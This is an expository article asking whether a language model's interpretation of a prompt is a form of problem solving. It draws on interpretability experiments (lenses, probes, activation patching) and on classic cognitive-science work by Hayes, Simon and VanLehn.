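# Is interpreting a prompt a form of problem solving in large language models, and where in the network does the solving happen?

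## How a language model processes a prompt, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text, called the prompt, continues, one small piece at a time. Its answer to a question is such a continuation. For example, Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". This answer requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call a question that requires an unstated intermediate fact a two-hop question. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the model on prompts of this form for 46 American cities, and it gave the right capital for 25. Most of its errors, on these prompts and on similar ones about cities elsewhere, stopped at the intermediate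 step, as when it answered "Florida" for Tampa.

When the model gets such a question right, finding Texas could be part of understanding the prompt, since "the state containing Dallas" describes Texas, or it could be the first step of solving the problem. Whether interpreting a prompt is itself problem solving, or only a preliminary to it, depends partly on what counts as solving and partly on where in the network each step takes place. Experiments can address where the steps take place, and they rely on a few facts about how these models are built.

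### Positions and layers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a separate internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The vector then passes through a fixed series of layers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range from 12 layers in small models to 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers, and its vectors hold 2,560 numbers each.

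A convenient picture is a grid with one column per position and one row per layer. The vector that runs up a column is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it, so that earlier contents persist unless some later layer cancels them. Within a layer, two components do this in turn. For position i, with incoming vector x_i, the layer computes

u_i = x_i + Attention(norm(x_1), …, norm(x_i))

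h_i = u_i + FFN(norm(u_i))

where norm rescales a vector to a standard range. FFN, the feedforward block, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only component that carries information from one column to another. In each attention "head", multiplication by learned matrices turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and mixes the corresponding values according to the match:

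α_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d)

head_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over j ≤ i

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each layer runs many such heads in parallel and combines their outputs. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of a text through all the layers.

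The condition j ≤ i means that information flows only from left to right. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a chicken did not cross the road "because it was too tired" or "too wide". The last word decides whether "it" means the chicken or the road. No later token can alter the column above "it", so the model has to resolve the pronoun at a position further to the right.

### Prefill and decoding

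A model processes the prompt and generates the answer in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates output tokens one at a time, feeding each back in as input. The model stores the keys and values for every position at every layer in the KV cache, so each new token can attend to them without the model recomputing them.

In *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, Li, Wang and Chen (2026) give the size of the cache as 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, for L layers, H key-value heads of dimension D, S tokens and b bytes per number. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this is about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. Three bytes would be enough to identify the token itself in the model's vocabulary. The size of the cache doesn't measure how much the model has worked out, but it shows that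 later positions draw on a large body of computed vectors rather than on the wording itself.

At a given layer, a position can obtain from earlier positions only what their lower layers have computed. If the top layers reach a conclusion at an early position, the middle layers at a later position cannot use it. To bring that conclusion back to the bottom layers, the model has to write it out as a token, as it does in a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many models write before their final answer. Here, immediate answering means answering without that help, and a later section discusses how much a model can do this way with its fixed number of layers.

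### What follows from reading in one direction

When a fact comes before the question, the question cannot influence what the model caches for that fact. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested models on a task that shows this limitation. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, so the model processes the list before anything indicates that counting will matter. They then gave the whole prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy could attend to the complete first copy, including the question. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened none, across seven commercial models of early 2025 and a range of benchmarks, all with immediate answering. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help,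 so the benefit came from the second reading, not just the extra tokens. The effect nearly vanished when the models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often begins by restating the request anyway.

The order of a prompt can matter even when the model has access to every relevant token as it answers. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, almost the same as with no passage. The models could still repeat the options correctly, so a failure to recall them did not explain the drop. The gap was close to zero in models whose attention runs in both directions.

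Ok and Lee also intervened in the models' processing. When they blocked the options from attending to the passage in the favourable order, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they took the unfavourable order and replaced the internal states of the options with those from the favourable one, accuracy rose by 6 points. They argue that when the options are encoded without the passage, the whole comparison is left to the final step. Under the left-to-right rule, the tokens of a passage that comes last can still attend to the options, so the matching could in principle happen there. The low scores suggest that these models do little of it this way. Encoding one part of the prompt without another does not always lower accuracy, since the favourable order does better even though the passage is encoded without the question.

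The other consequence concerns the last token of the prompt, which is "is" in the Dallas example and usually a marker that opens the model's turn in a chat system. Its column can draw on the entire prompt, so the model finishes reading the prompt there, and the top of the same column produces the first token of the answer. Engineers therefore count that token as a product of prefill. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) defines prefill as processing the entire input to generate the first output token. *HyPAIC* (2026), a hardware design for running large models on a personal machine, describes it as the phase that receives the tokens, understands their content and generates the first token.

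For a one-word answer such as "Austin", then, the model does everything from processing the wording to finding the solution before decoding begins. Some of the interpreting can also continue into decoding. In Ok and Lee's experiment, letting the models write out their reasoning cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 points to 7.5, presumably because the newly written tokens could attend to both passage and options. Reading and answering therefore cannot be separated by time. Researchers have to look for the division among the layers and positions of the grid, which requires ways of telling what a given cell contains.

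### Reading a cell: probes and lenses

The oldest approach is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on internal states. They collect vectors h from one layer and position over many prompts, label each with some property y, such as whether a word problem calls for addition or subtraction, and fit a function like

p(y | h) = softmax(A h + b)

If the probe predicts the label on new prompts, the vector contains the information in an easily readable form. A probe finds only the property its designer chose to look for. It may also pick up information that the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A sufficiently flexible probe may also do part of the computation itself. For example, a probe that outputs the sum of two numbers may have found the sum in the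 vector, or found the two numbers and added them.

Lenses require no labels. The logit lens takes the vector h from any cell and treats it as though it had already reached the top of the network:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is a ranked list of vocabulary words. This method works to the extent that the middle layers use the same internal coordinates as the last one, and training doesn't guarantee that they do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that the method failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. That training is a drawback for studying intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on a two-hop prompt with "Mars" as the intermediate step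 and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up the network, skipping Mars.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens instead. It rests on a causal question: if one nudges the vector at layer ℓ and position t, how does the final layer change, at that position and at all later ones? The matrix of these sensitivities is the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand text samples, which gives one matrix per layer:

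J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, the correction comes from the model's derivatives, not from a decoder trained on its outputs. The top-ranked words are those that, on average across contexts, the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, whereas the logit lens gave only fragments below 58% of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues later used the Jacobian lens to argue that the middle layers contain a shared workspace for reasoning.

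The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token word, and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise, for reasons that remain unclear. Averaging also works better for some words than others. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens ranks a country's name first or second at its own token from layer 1 on, while the words from their antonym task rank only about 200th at layer 4. They also found that words with more dictionary senses do worse. The lens's most serious limitation for studying problem solving is that it returns a flat list. The list may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate, but a problem representation, meaning an internal encoding of what is given, what is asked and how they are connected, consists largely of relations.

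### Changing a cell: patching and ablation

To find out whether the model uses what a cell contains, researchers alter the cell and watch the output. In activation patching they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a single internal state from the first run into the second, and let the remaining layers recompute. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used pairs of word problems with the same numbers, 5 and 3, in which one character buys things and another eats them. The "clean" problem has the answer 8 and the "corrupted" one the answer 2. For each run they take the difference

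LD = logit(clean answer) − logit(corrupted answer)

and score the patched state by

e = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the copied state changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Researchers repeat the measurement for each layer and average the scores over many pairs.

The choice of pair determines what the score measures. With equal numbers and different verbs, a high score marks a state that carries the operation. Cheng and colleagues also used pairs with the same operation and different numbers, and there a high score points to the operands or the result. Patching is blunt in another way, since it transfers everything in the cell, including whatever attention had gathered there from other positions. A finer edit uses the direction d that a lens assigns to a word. Zahedi and colleagues remove the part of h that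 lies along the old word's direction and put a multiple s of that amount along the new one's:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

Ablation removes part of the computation instead of replacing it. Researchers may set the output of an attention head to zero, delete one direction from a vector, or block attention from one group of tokens to another, as Ok and Lee did with options and passage. If the removed part is necessary, performance should drop. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. When the question came after the image, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came before the image, blocking the same attention made no difference to accuracy, but blocking attention to the image lowered it by 9.6 points. Plausibly, the image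 positions already held the relevant information from the question.

Small or absent effects are hard to interpret, though. The cut in that experiment blocked only the direct path, so information from the question could still reach the answer through the tokens in between. Other components may also take over the function of one that researchers remove. A large drop in performance is also ambiguous, because deleting part of a vector can produce a state unlike any the model normally encounters, which may impair the model generally rather than disrupt only the function being studied.

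### Information that is present and information that is used

Reading and editing can give very different results, as the Dallas prompt shows. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the Jacobian lens finds "Texas" at two token positions. "Texas" ranks highly from layer 6 at the token "Dallas", and it appears at layer 23 at the last prompt position, "is", three layers before "Austin". Based on the lens alone, the model seems to take the second hop, from state to capital, at the last position.

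Zahedi and colleagues tested both places by swapping the state for another, for example California for Texas. At the city token, the swap made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and random edits never did so. At the last position, it succeeded in at most 8%. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last position made the model answer "California", so it changed the output without changing which state the model used to compute a capital. They conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of the state at the city token. The results support this well for this model and prompt format, but they are weaker evidence that the model doesn't also use the last position, which may hold the state in a form that the lens direction misses.

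Their prompts about cities outside the United States show the opposite mismatch. At the last position, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks like a memorised link from city to capital with no intermediate step. Yet swapping the country at the city token still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs.

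## What would make interpretation a form of problem solving

Whether finding "Texas" in a prompt about Dallas counts as problem solving depends on the definition. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, a survey of the psychology research, remarks that one can view almost any human activity as solving a problem. Under a definition that loose, reading trivially qualifies. From the 1960s on, researchers arrived at a stricter definition by writing programs that read a problem and then solved it, which required them to specify what the reading should produce.

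### From sentences to equations

*Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) described STUDENT, a program that took algebra story problems written in a restricted form of English. It reduced the text to simple "kernel" sentences, turned those into simultaneous equations, and solved the equations. When the wording was ambiguous, the program could adopt one reading and report that assumption to the user.

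In STUDENT, interpretation ends and solving begins when the equations are complete. The program translates problems into equations using mostly grammar and a few mathematical phrases such as "twice as many", along with a little stored knowledge. For example, it needs the formula relating distance, rate and time to handle rate problems.

People do not always translate this way. Herbert Simon and John Hayes, in a chapter of Klahr's *Conference Proceedings from the Tenth Annual Carnegie Cognition Symposium* (1976), recount an experiment from 1966 in which Paige and Simon gave people problems that described impossible situations. In one, a man has seven times as many quarters as dimes, yet the dimes are worth $2.50 more than the quarters. With x for the number of dimes, some people wrote down what the text says:

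10x = 250 + 25(7x)

Some solvers wrote an equation that gives a negative number of dimes. Others put the 250 on the left-hand side, which makes the quarters worth more than the dimes, as they would have to be. A third group objected that the problem contradicted itself. The first group could have worked from the wording alone, but the other two must have compared it with some idea of the coins themselves, which was neither in the text nor part of the answer.

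### Understanding as the construction of a problem space

In "Understanding Written Problem Instructions" (1974), Hayes and Simon theorized that understanding a problem means constructing a problem space, which consists of a starting state, operators that change one state into another, and a test for whether a state is the goal. The solver then searches this space for a sequence of operators that leads from the start to the goal, and no longer needs the text.

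Their program UNDERSTAND carried out the first part. Simon and Hayes illustrate it with a puzzle about three monsters, small, medium and large, who hold three crystal globes of the same three sizes. Each monster has a globe of the wrong size, and they must pass the globes around, under certain rules, until every globe matches its holder. The program first parses the sentences. It then picks out the objects (monsters and globes) and the relations among them (size and holding), and builds a list structure that can record any arrangement:

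Monster 1 (medium): holds Globe 1 (small)

Monster 2 (small): holds Globe 2 (large)

Monster 3 (large): holds Globe 3 (medium)

Next it looks for whatever changes these relations and finds that one monster can give a globe to another. It matches "give" to a general MOVE operation already in memory. Finally, it gives that operation a description of the list structure, so that giving a globe means deleting it from one monster's list and adding it to another's. At that point the program has understood the puzzle, although it has not made any moves towards solving it. Simon and Hayes point out that most people could, in the same sense, understand the instruction to prove the Four Colour Theorem, which was unproved at the time.

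The program doesn't use the meaning of "monster", so any noun would do. The people who did best on the puzzle also ignored the story. One of them read the sentence about quantum mechanics and said, "Forget that garbage." Two people who took the story seriously, one worrying about energy levels and the other about monster etiquette, failed to understand the puzzle at all. Ignoring what the words mean doesn't work for every text, though. When the researchers rewrote a river-crossing puzzle in nonsense words, many readers took the crossing for a hunt, because they could no longer use their knowledge of rivers to understand the instructions.

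This theory treats interpretation as laborious but still preliminary to problem solving, which fits the behaviour of one of Hayes and Simon's own subjects badly. His puzzle concerned a tea ceremony in which a host performs five tasks for two guests, and by the end all the tasks must have passed to the senior guest. The instructions allow anyone present to ask another, "Honored Sir, may I perform this onerous task for you?" He took this as an offer to help, which leaves the task with its original owner. Then he noticed that the goal required tasks to change hands and that he had no operator for transferring them. He went back to the sentence and found the other reading, in which the speaker takes the task over. UNDERSTAND had no procedure for doing what he did, which was to form a hypothesis about the meaning and replace it after finding that it made the puzzle unsolvable.

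VanLehn therefore warns against assuming that understanding is complete before search begins, since the two often alternate or blend. In one of his examples, the interpretation almost entirely determined the answer. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A 60-year-old man immediately answered that it would take two trips, because there were 400 pounds to move. A nine-year-old girl given the same words imagined the boat going back and forth and worked out a sequence of crossings. The man constructed a problem space like hers only after the experimenter told him that someone had to row the boat back.

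### The same puzzle in different words

If understanding produces a problem space, how much does the wording matter when the space stays the same? Psychologists call two puzzles isomorphic if their states and legal moves correspond one to one. Changing only the characters makes little difference. People solved the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals crossing a river just as fast when the characters were elves and men. Other changes matter a great deal. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves three disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to VanLehn, solution times ranged from 1.83 to 29.39 minutes, a ratio of 16 to 1.

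The monster puzzle is one of these versions. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, compare it with a version in which the monsters keep their globes and change the globes' sizes instead. The second version takes about twice as long to solve, although every move in one corresponds to a move in the other. Its rules are harder to apply because the solver has to imagine a globe's new size, hold it in mind and compare it with another monster's globe to check whether the change is allowed. In the first version, the solver can check whether a monster may receive a globe by comparing two existing globes.

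The pattern of moves suggests that nearly all the difference in difficulty arose while people were still learning to apply the rules, even though everyone had read the instructions before starting. Kotovsky and Kushmerick report that people began to move before they knew the rules, made illegal moves, and learned the rules by being corrected. This exploration took up most of the time and brought them no closer to the goal. In the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, at a similar speed in every version.

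However, part of that time was due to limited memory rather than failure to understand the rules. In Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model, working memory holds about five items. Each rule initially takes up three or four items in the version where globes move and four or five in the version where globes change size, which leaves little room for planning even two moves ahead. With practice, each rule takes up only one item. *Thinking With a Mouse* also supports the role of memory. People who could manipulate the size-changing puzzle directly on a screen solved it in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper. The isomorphs therefore show that a reader's representation of a problem can make it much easier or harder, but they do not cleanly separate the effort of building the representation from the effort of using it.

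### Interpretation as inference to the cheapest explanation

Hayes and Simon's theory applies to texts that pose a problem. A more radical theory treats interpreting any text as solving a problem. In *Interpretation As Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) define the interpretation of a text as the minimal explanation of why it would be true. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. The listener interprets a sentence by trying to prove its logical form from what speaker and listener both know, and each assumption the listener has to make counts against the interpretation.

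Take the sentence "The Boston office called." An office cannot make a phone call, so the caller x must be a person with some link to the office y. The phrase "Boston office" also leaves open how the office is related to Boston, z. The listener therefore has to explain six things at once:

call(x) ∧ person(x) ∧ linked(x, y) ∧ office(y) ∧ related(z, y) ∧ Boston(z)

Suppose, for illustration, that assuming any one of the six propositions adds a penalty of 10. The listener knows of an office in Boston and knows that Ana works there. Being in a city is one way for an office to be related to it, and working for an office is one way for a person to be linked to it. Five of the propositions therefore follow from shared knowledge. The listener has to assume only the call, which is the sentence's new information, so the total penalty is 10. The listener could instead suppose that some unknown person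 rang from an unknown office in New York that handles Boston accounts. This also explains the sentence, but only Boston's existence is already known, so the penalty is 50. Choosing the explanation with the lowest penalty settles who called, which office it was and what "Boston" means in the phrase, all in one inference.

On this account, interpretation has every component of problem solving: a goal, many candidate solutions, and a criterion for choosing among them. But the account mainly specifies which interpretation is best and how a program could find it. A reader might reach the same interpretation without comparing any alternatives, by remembering from many similar sentences that "the Boston office" usually means the people who work there.

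### Comprehension as recognition

The opposing view starts from evidence that people quickly recognize what a problem is about. VanLehn describes a 1977 study by Hinsley, Hayes and Simon in which experimenters slowly read algebra problems aloud. More than half the listeners identified the type of problem before hearing a fifth of the text. After the words "A river steamer", one of them said it would be "one of those river things with upstream, downstream, and still water". VanLehn explains that an expert stores a schema for each familiar type, with a description of the problem and a procedure for solving it. On this account, the expert understands a problem by recognizing its type and filling in the particulars, then follows the procedure instead of searching for a solution.

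Even so, the expert has to infer some features of the problem. One river schema applies only if the two trips take equally long, and a text may just say that the boat travelled 12 hours downstream and 12 hours back, so the reader has to notice that the times are equal. VanLehn reports evidence that physics experts derive such features and novices don't.

Neuroscience provides a different argument for separating language from reasoning. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) review brain-imaging studies of a network of regions in the left hemisphere that respond when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic or reason. These regions respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park, and even severe damage to them can leave a person's knowledge and thinking intact.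 Casto and colleagues conclude that the language system reaches only a shallow understanding, in which it recognises words, works out how they fit together, and forms an approximate meaning based on how people use them.

Casto and colleagues propose that deep understanding requires the language system to export its result to other brain regions, which build models of minds, objects and places. The clearest evidence concerns a network for thinking about other people's beliefs. This network responds when someone reads a story about what a character believes, even if no question follows, and when someone watches a silent film that calls for the same kind of thinking. They acknowledge that strong evidence exists for very few systems so far, and that researchers have no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a text.

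Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues had earlier applied a similar division to language models. They distinguish formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to do things in the world. Early models such as GPT-2 had much formal competence but little functional competence, which shows that a system can handle language well without reasoning well. Working out what a difficult prompt means may still require more than formal competence. Casto and colleagues' proposal suggests that it does for people, since the brain regions that build a model of the situation also serve tasks that involve no language.

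### Three positions on language models

Applied to language models, these accounts suggest three positions. The first is that reading a prompt is recognition, and solving happens in the steps the model writes out afterwards. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues and Casto and colleagues give the best support for the first of these claims, at least for early models. Casto and colleagues offer GPT-2 as the clearest example of a system that processes language only shallowly. Neither group endorses the second claim. They look for deeper processing in added components, such as vision models and logic provers, and in specialised parts that larger models may develop inside the network through training on text alone.

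The second position is that reading already includes solving. This follows from Hobbs and colleagues' account of interpretation in general, if solving means finding the best of many candidate explanations. Gurnee and colleagues hold a version of this position for language models. They argue that the middle layers contain a shared workspace for reasoning, and the model runs those layers on the prompt before it writes anything. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* also looks for reasoning without written steps, and reports suggestive evidence that early layers favour an intuitive wrong answer even when the model's final answer is correct.

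The third position is that the boundary depends on the task or on the definition. VanLehn defends it for people with an example: Al is bigger than Carl, Bob is smaller than Carl, who is smallest? A reader may think "it can't be Carl, because Bob is smaller", which adds a conclusion to what the text says without replacing anything. VanLehn calls this an elaboration, and a few elaborations are enough to answer the question. If elaboration is part of understanding, the reader solved the problem just by understanding it, but if it is part of search, the reader began solving the problem while still taking in the facts. Going from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas is the same kind of step. Casto and colleagues make a related concession about language models, that the line between formal and functional competence is hard to draw where meaning is concerned.

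VanLehn thinks the choice matters because, if elaboration is a kind of search, then what psychologists know about search, such as how people choose their next step, should also apply to elaboration. Similarly, describing a language model's interpretation of a prompt as problem solving is informative only if it leads us to expect something in the network that recognition would not produce.

### Four tests

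In the older theories, STUDENT and UNDERSTAND both build something between the text and the solution, so the first test is whether a language model builds an intermediate representation that is neither the wording nor the answer. This representation should stay much the same when a problem is paraphrased, and change when the same words and numbers are related differently. Stability under paraphrase is not enough, since Casto and colleagues note that the brain's language system represents paraphrases, and even translations, in similar ways, and they still call its understanding shallow. The representation must also encode what the problem asks and how the given facts bear on it.

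The second test is whether the model uses this representation to reach its answer. In Hayes and Simon's theory, the search works from the problem space, not the text, which is why the man and the girl gave different answers to the same river puzzle. If a researcher changes the representation inside a model but not the prompt, the model should give the correct answer to the changed problem. Zahedi and colleagues ran this kind of test for a single fact when they swapped Texas for California at the city token.

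A model could pass both tests by recalling a familiar problem together with its solution. The third test is therefore whether the representation combines with new content, such as invented names, unfamiliar numbers or a rule introduced in the prompt. People who rely on recognition tend to overlook what is different about a new problem. In a 1942 experiment by Luchins, people who had solved a series of water-jug problems with one sequence of steps often used it again on a problem that had a much shorter solution. Success with new content rules out a memorised answer, but the model could still be using a schema with slots for the details, like the expert's schema for river problems.

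The last test is whether a model does more work when a prompt is harder to interpret. A model that has to work out what a prompt means should need more processing for a convoluted description than for a plain one of equal length and familiarity, whereas a model that merely recognises the meaning should need little more. People take longer when interpretation is harder, but a language model applies the same number of layers to every token. Its extra work would have to appear as a representation that forms in later layers or draws on more positions, or as more errors when there are too few layers to finish the work. The comparison is fair only if the calculation that follows is equally hard in both cases. The monster puzzles show that this is difficult to arrange, because rewording a problem can also change how much the solver has to keep in mind.

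## From word fragments to settled meanings

Before a model can get from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas, it has to combine tokens into words, group the words into phrases, and track which property belongs to which thing. Looking up stored patterns might be enough for some of this work, but other parts seem to require choosing between several readings.

### Putting words together

A word such as "table" can reach the model as one token or as two, "ta" and "ble". When the word is split, the model has to rebuild it, and can do so only at the last fragment because attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in twelve models, the newest of them from 2024. They artificially split English words that a model's vocabulary contains whole, then compared the model's state at the last fragment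 with its state for the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

Busigin and Pinter's most detailed results concern Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The split "po|or" works well, with a similarity of 0.91, but "err|or" fails, with 0.48. Both end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment. They copied the output of the second layer's attention from the successful run into the failed one. Across about 6,400 such pairs, this moved the final state 53% of the way to the other word, making "err|or" look more like "poor". Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

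Other pairs shared the first fragment, such as "fo|lder", which works, and "fo|od", which doesn't. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feedforward block closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier fragment, and the feedforward block combines that information with the last fragment. The same attention patch had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

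Longer words take more layers, because the fragments in between relay the signal. Two-fragment words are mostly complete by the third layer and six-fragment words by the seventh. Across the twelve models, the process happens mostly in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. It is fastest in models whose attention has direct access to the distance between tokens.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the feedforward block does not simply retrieve a stored word. When they scaled its output up from zero, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence, since scaling a retrieved vector would also raise the similarity gradually. The model's failures are more informative. After "ad|vanced" it continues much as it does after the intact word, but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". A system that tried out several readings should have found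 "advanced".

Later layers seldom repair such a failure. A linear score computed from the third layer's state already ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time. However, the tokenizer would normally keep these words whole, so training would have done little to teach the model the odd splits. The method also cannot cover rare names and technical terms, because tokenizers always split them and there is no intact version to compare with.

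### Inferring the structure of a sentence

Grouping words into phrases can require information from much further away. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" as the subject, then find that the sentence has no verb. The subject is "the old", and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence.

The inside-outside algorithm, a standard method in computational linguistics since 1979, handles such cases by scoring every possible phrase. A tiny grammar is enough to show how it works. The fractions are the probabilities of the rules:

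Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase (1)

NounPhrase → "the" Noun (1/2) or "the" Adjective Noun (1/2)

VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase (1)

Noun → "old" (1/4), "man" (1/4) or "boat" (1/2)

Adjective → "old" (1)

Verb → "man" (1/2) or "sail" (1/2)

The inside pass works from the words upwards. For each stretch of words, it computes the probability that a given category produces exactly those words:

inside("the old", NounPhrase) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

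inside("the old man", NounPhrase) = 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8

inside("the boat", NounPhrase) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

inside("man the boat", VerbPhrase) = 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

The two candidates for the subject tie. The outside pass then works from the whole sentence downwards, and computes how probable the surrounding words are if the stretch belongs to that category:

outside("the old", NounPhrase) = inside("man the boat", VerbPhrase) = 1/8

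outside("the old man", NounPhrase) = inside("the boat", VerbPhrase) = 0

The second value is zero because a verb phrase has to start with a verb. Multiplying inside by outside gives 1/64 for "the old" and 0 for "the old man". The whole sentence also has probability 1/64, so the subject must be "the old". The outside pass can also predict a missing word. If the sentence has five words and the last is unknown, "boat" gets a probability of 1/2, and "old" and "man" get 1/4 each. The algorithm reuses the scores of short stretches to score longer ones, so it never has to list complete structures.

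Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested whether transformers learn something similar. The training sentences came from a randomly generated grammar with three levels, in which every symbol expands into two or three others. This allows 1,872 different tree shapes, and three adjacent symbols may have come from the same parent symbol or from different ones. The models learned to predict the last token of each sentence without seeing the trees. Parley tested them on sentences in which every symbol had expanded into three, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 training sentences. Models with 6 and 12 layers came close to matching the predictions of the inside-outside algorithm, which are the best possible.

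Probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol by about the middle layer. The prediction of the last token then improved gradually over the second half of the network. Parley interprets this as an inside pass followed by an outside pass. A comparison also suggests that inferring the structure takes extra depth. A three-layer model reached the optimum when every sentence had the same shape, with each layer adding one level of the grammar. Three layers fell short when the shape varied, even after Parley made the network wider and trained it for longer.

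These results show that a transformer can learn to infer hidden structure from bare strings. They are weaker evidence that it runs this particular algorithm, because probing would give similar results for any procedure that works out the structure before predicting. Parley did not edit the hidden symbols to see whether the prediction changed. Ordinary models, by contrast, learn from text in which facts and meaning help settle the grammar. Many real sentences, such as Parley's example "I saw him with the binoculars", stay ambiguous even to someone who knows all the rules, whereas nearly every sentence of the artificial grammar has only one valid structure.

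Some evidence comes from ordinary models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) measured how internal features causally affect continuations that fit each reading of a garden-path sentence, and found that the models encode several readings at once. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences with plain versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The part of the internal states that is predictable from context showed nearly the same pattern of similarities between words in both versions, which suggests that this part reflects the correct structure. However, as with the pronoun in the sentence about the chicken, the model can correct a misreading of "old" in "The old man the boat" only at a later position.

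### How an ambiguous word settles

If a model holds several readings, at some point it may have to commit to one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment on when this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two:

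e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the word is simply country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the state at the blended word in every layer. To see which country the state resembled, they measured how far it had moved along the line between the two pure cases:

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

In the early layers, the share was roughly proportional to the mixture, so a blend with 30% of country A gave a state about 30% of the way to A. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the researchers place the start of the workspace, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. The Jacobian lens results matched this pattern, as pure country names became readable after a few layers, but with the most ambiguous blends a country appeared only at about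 the 38% point.

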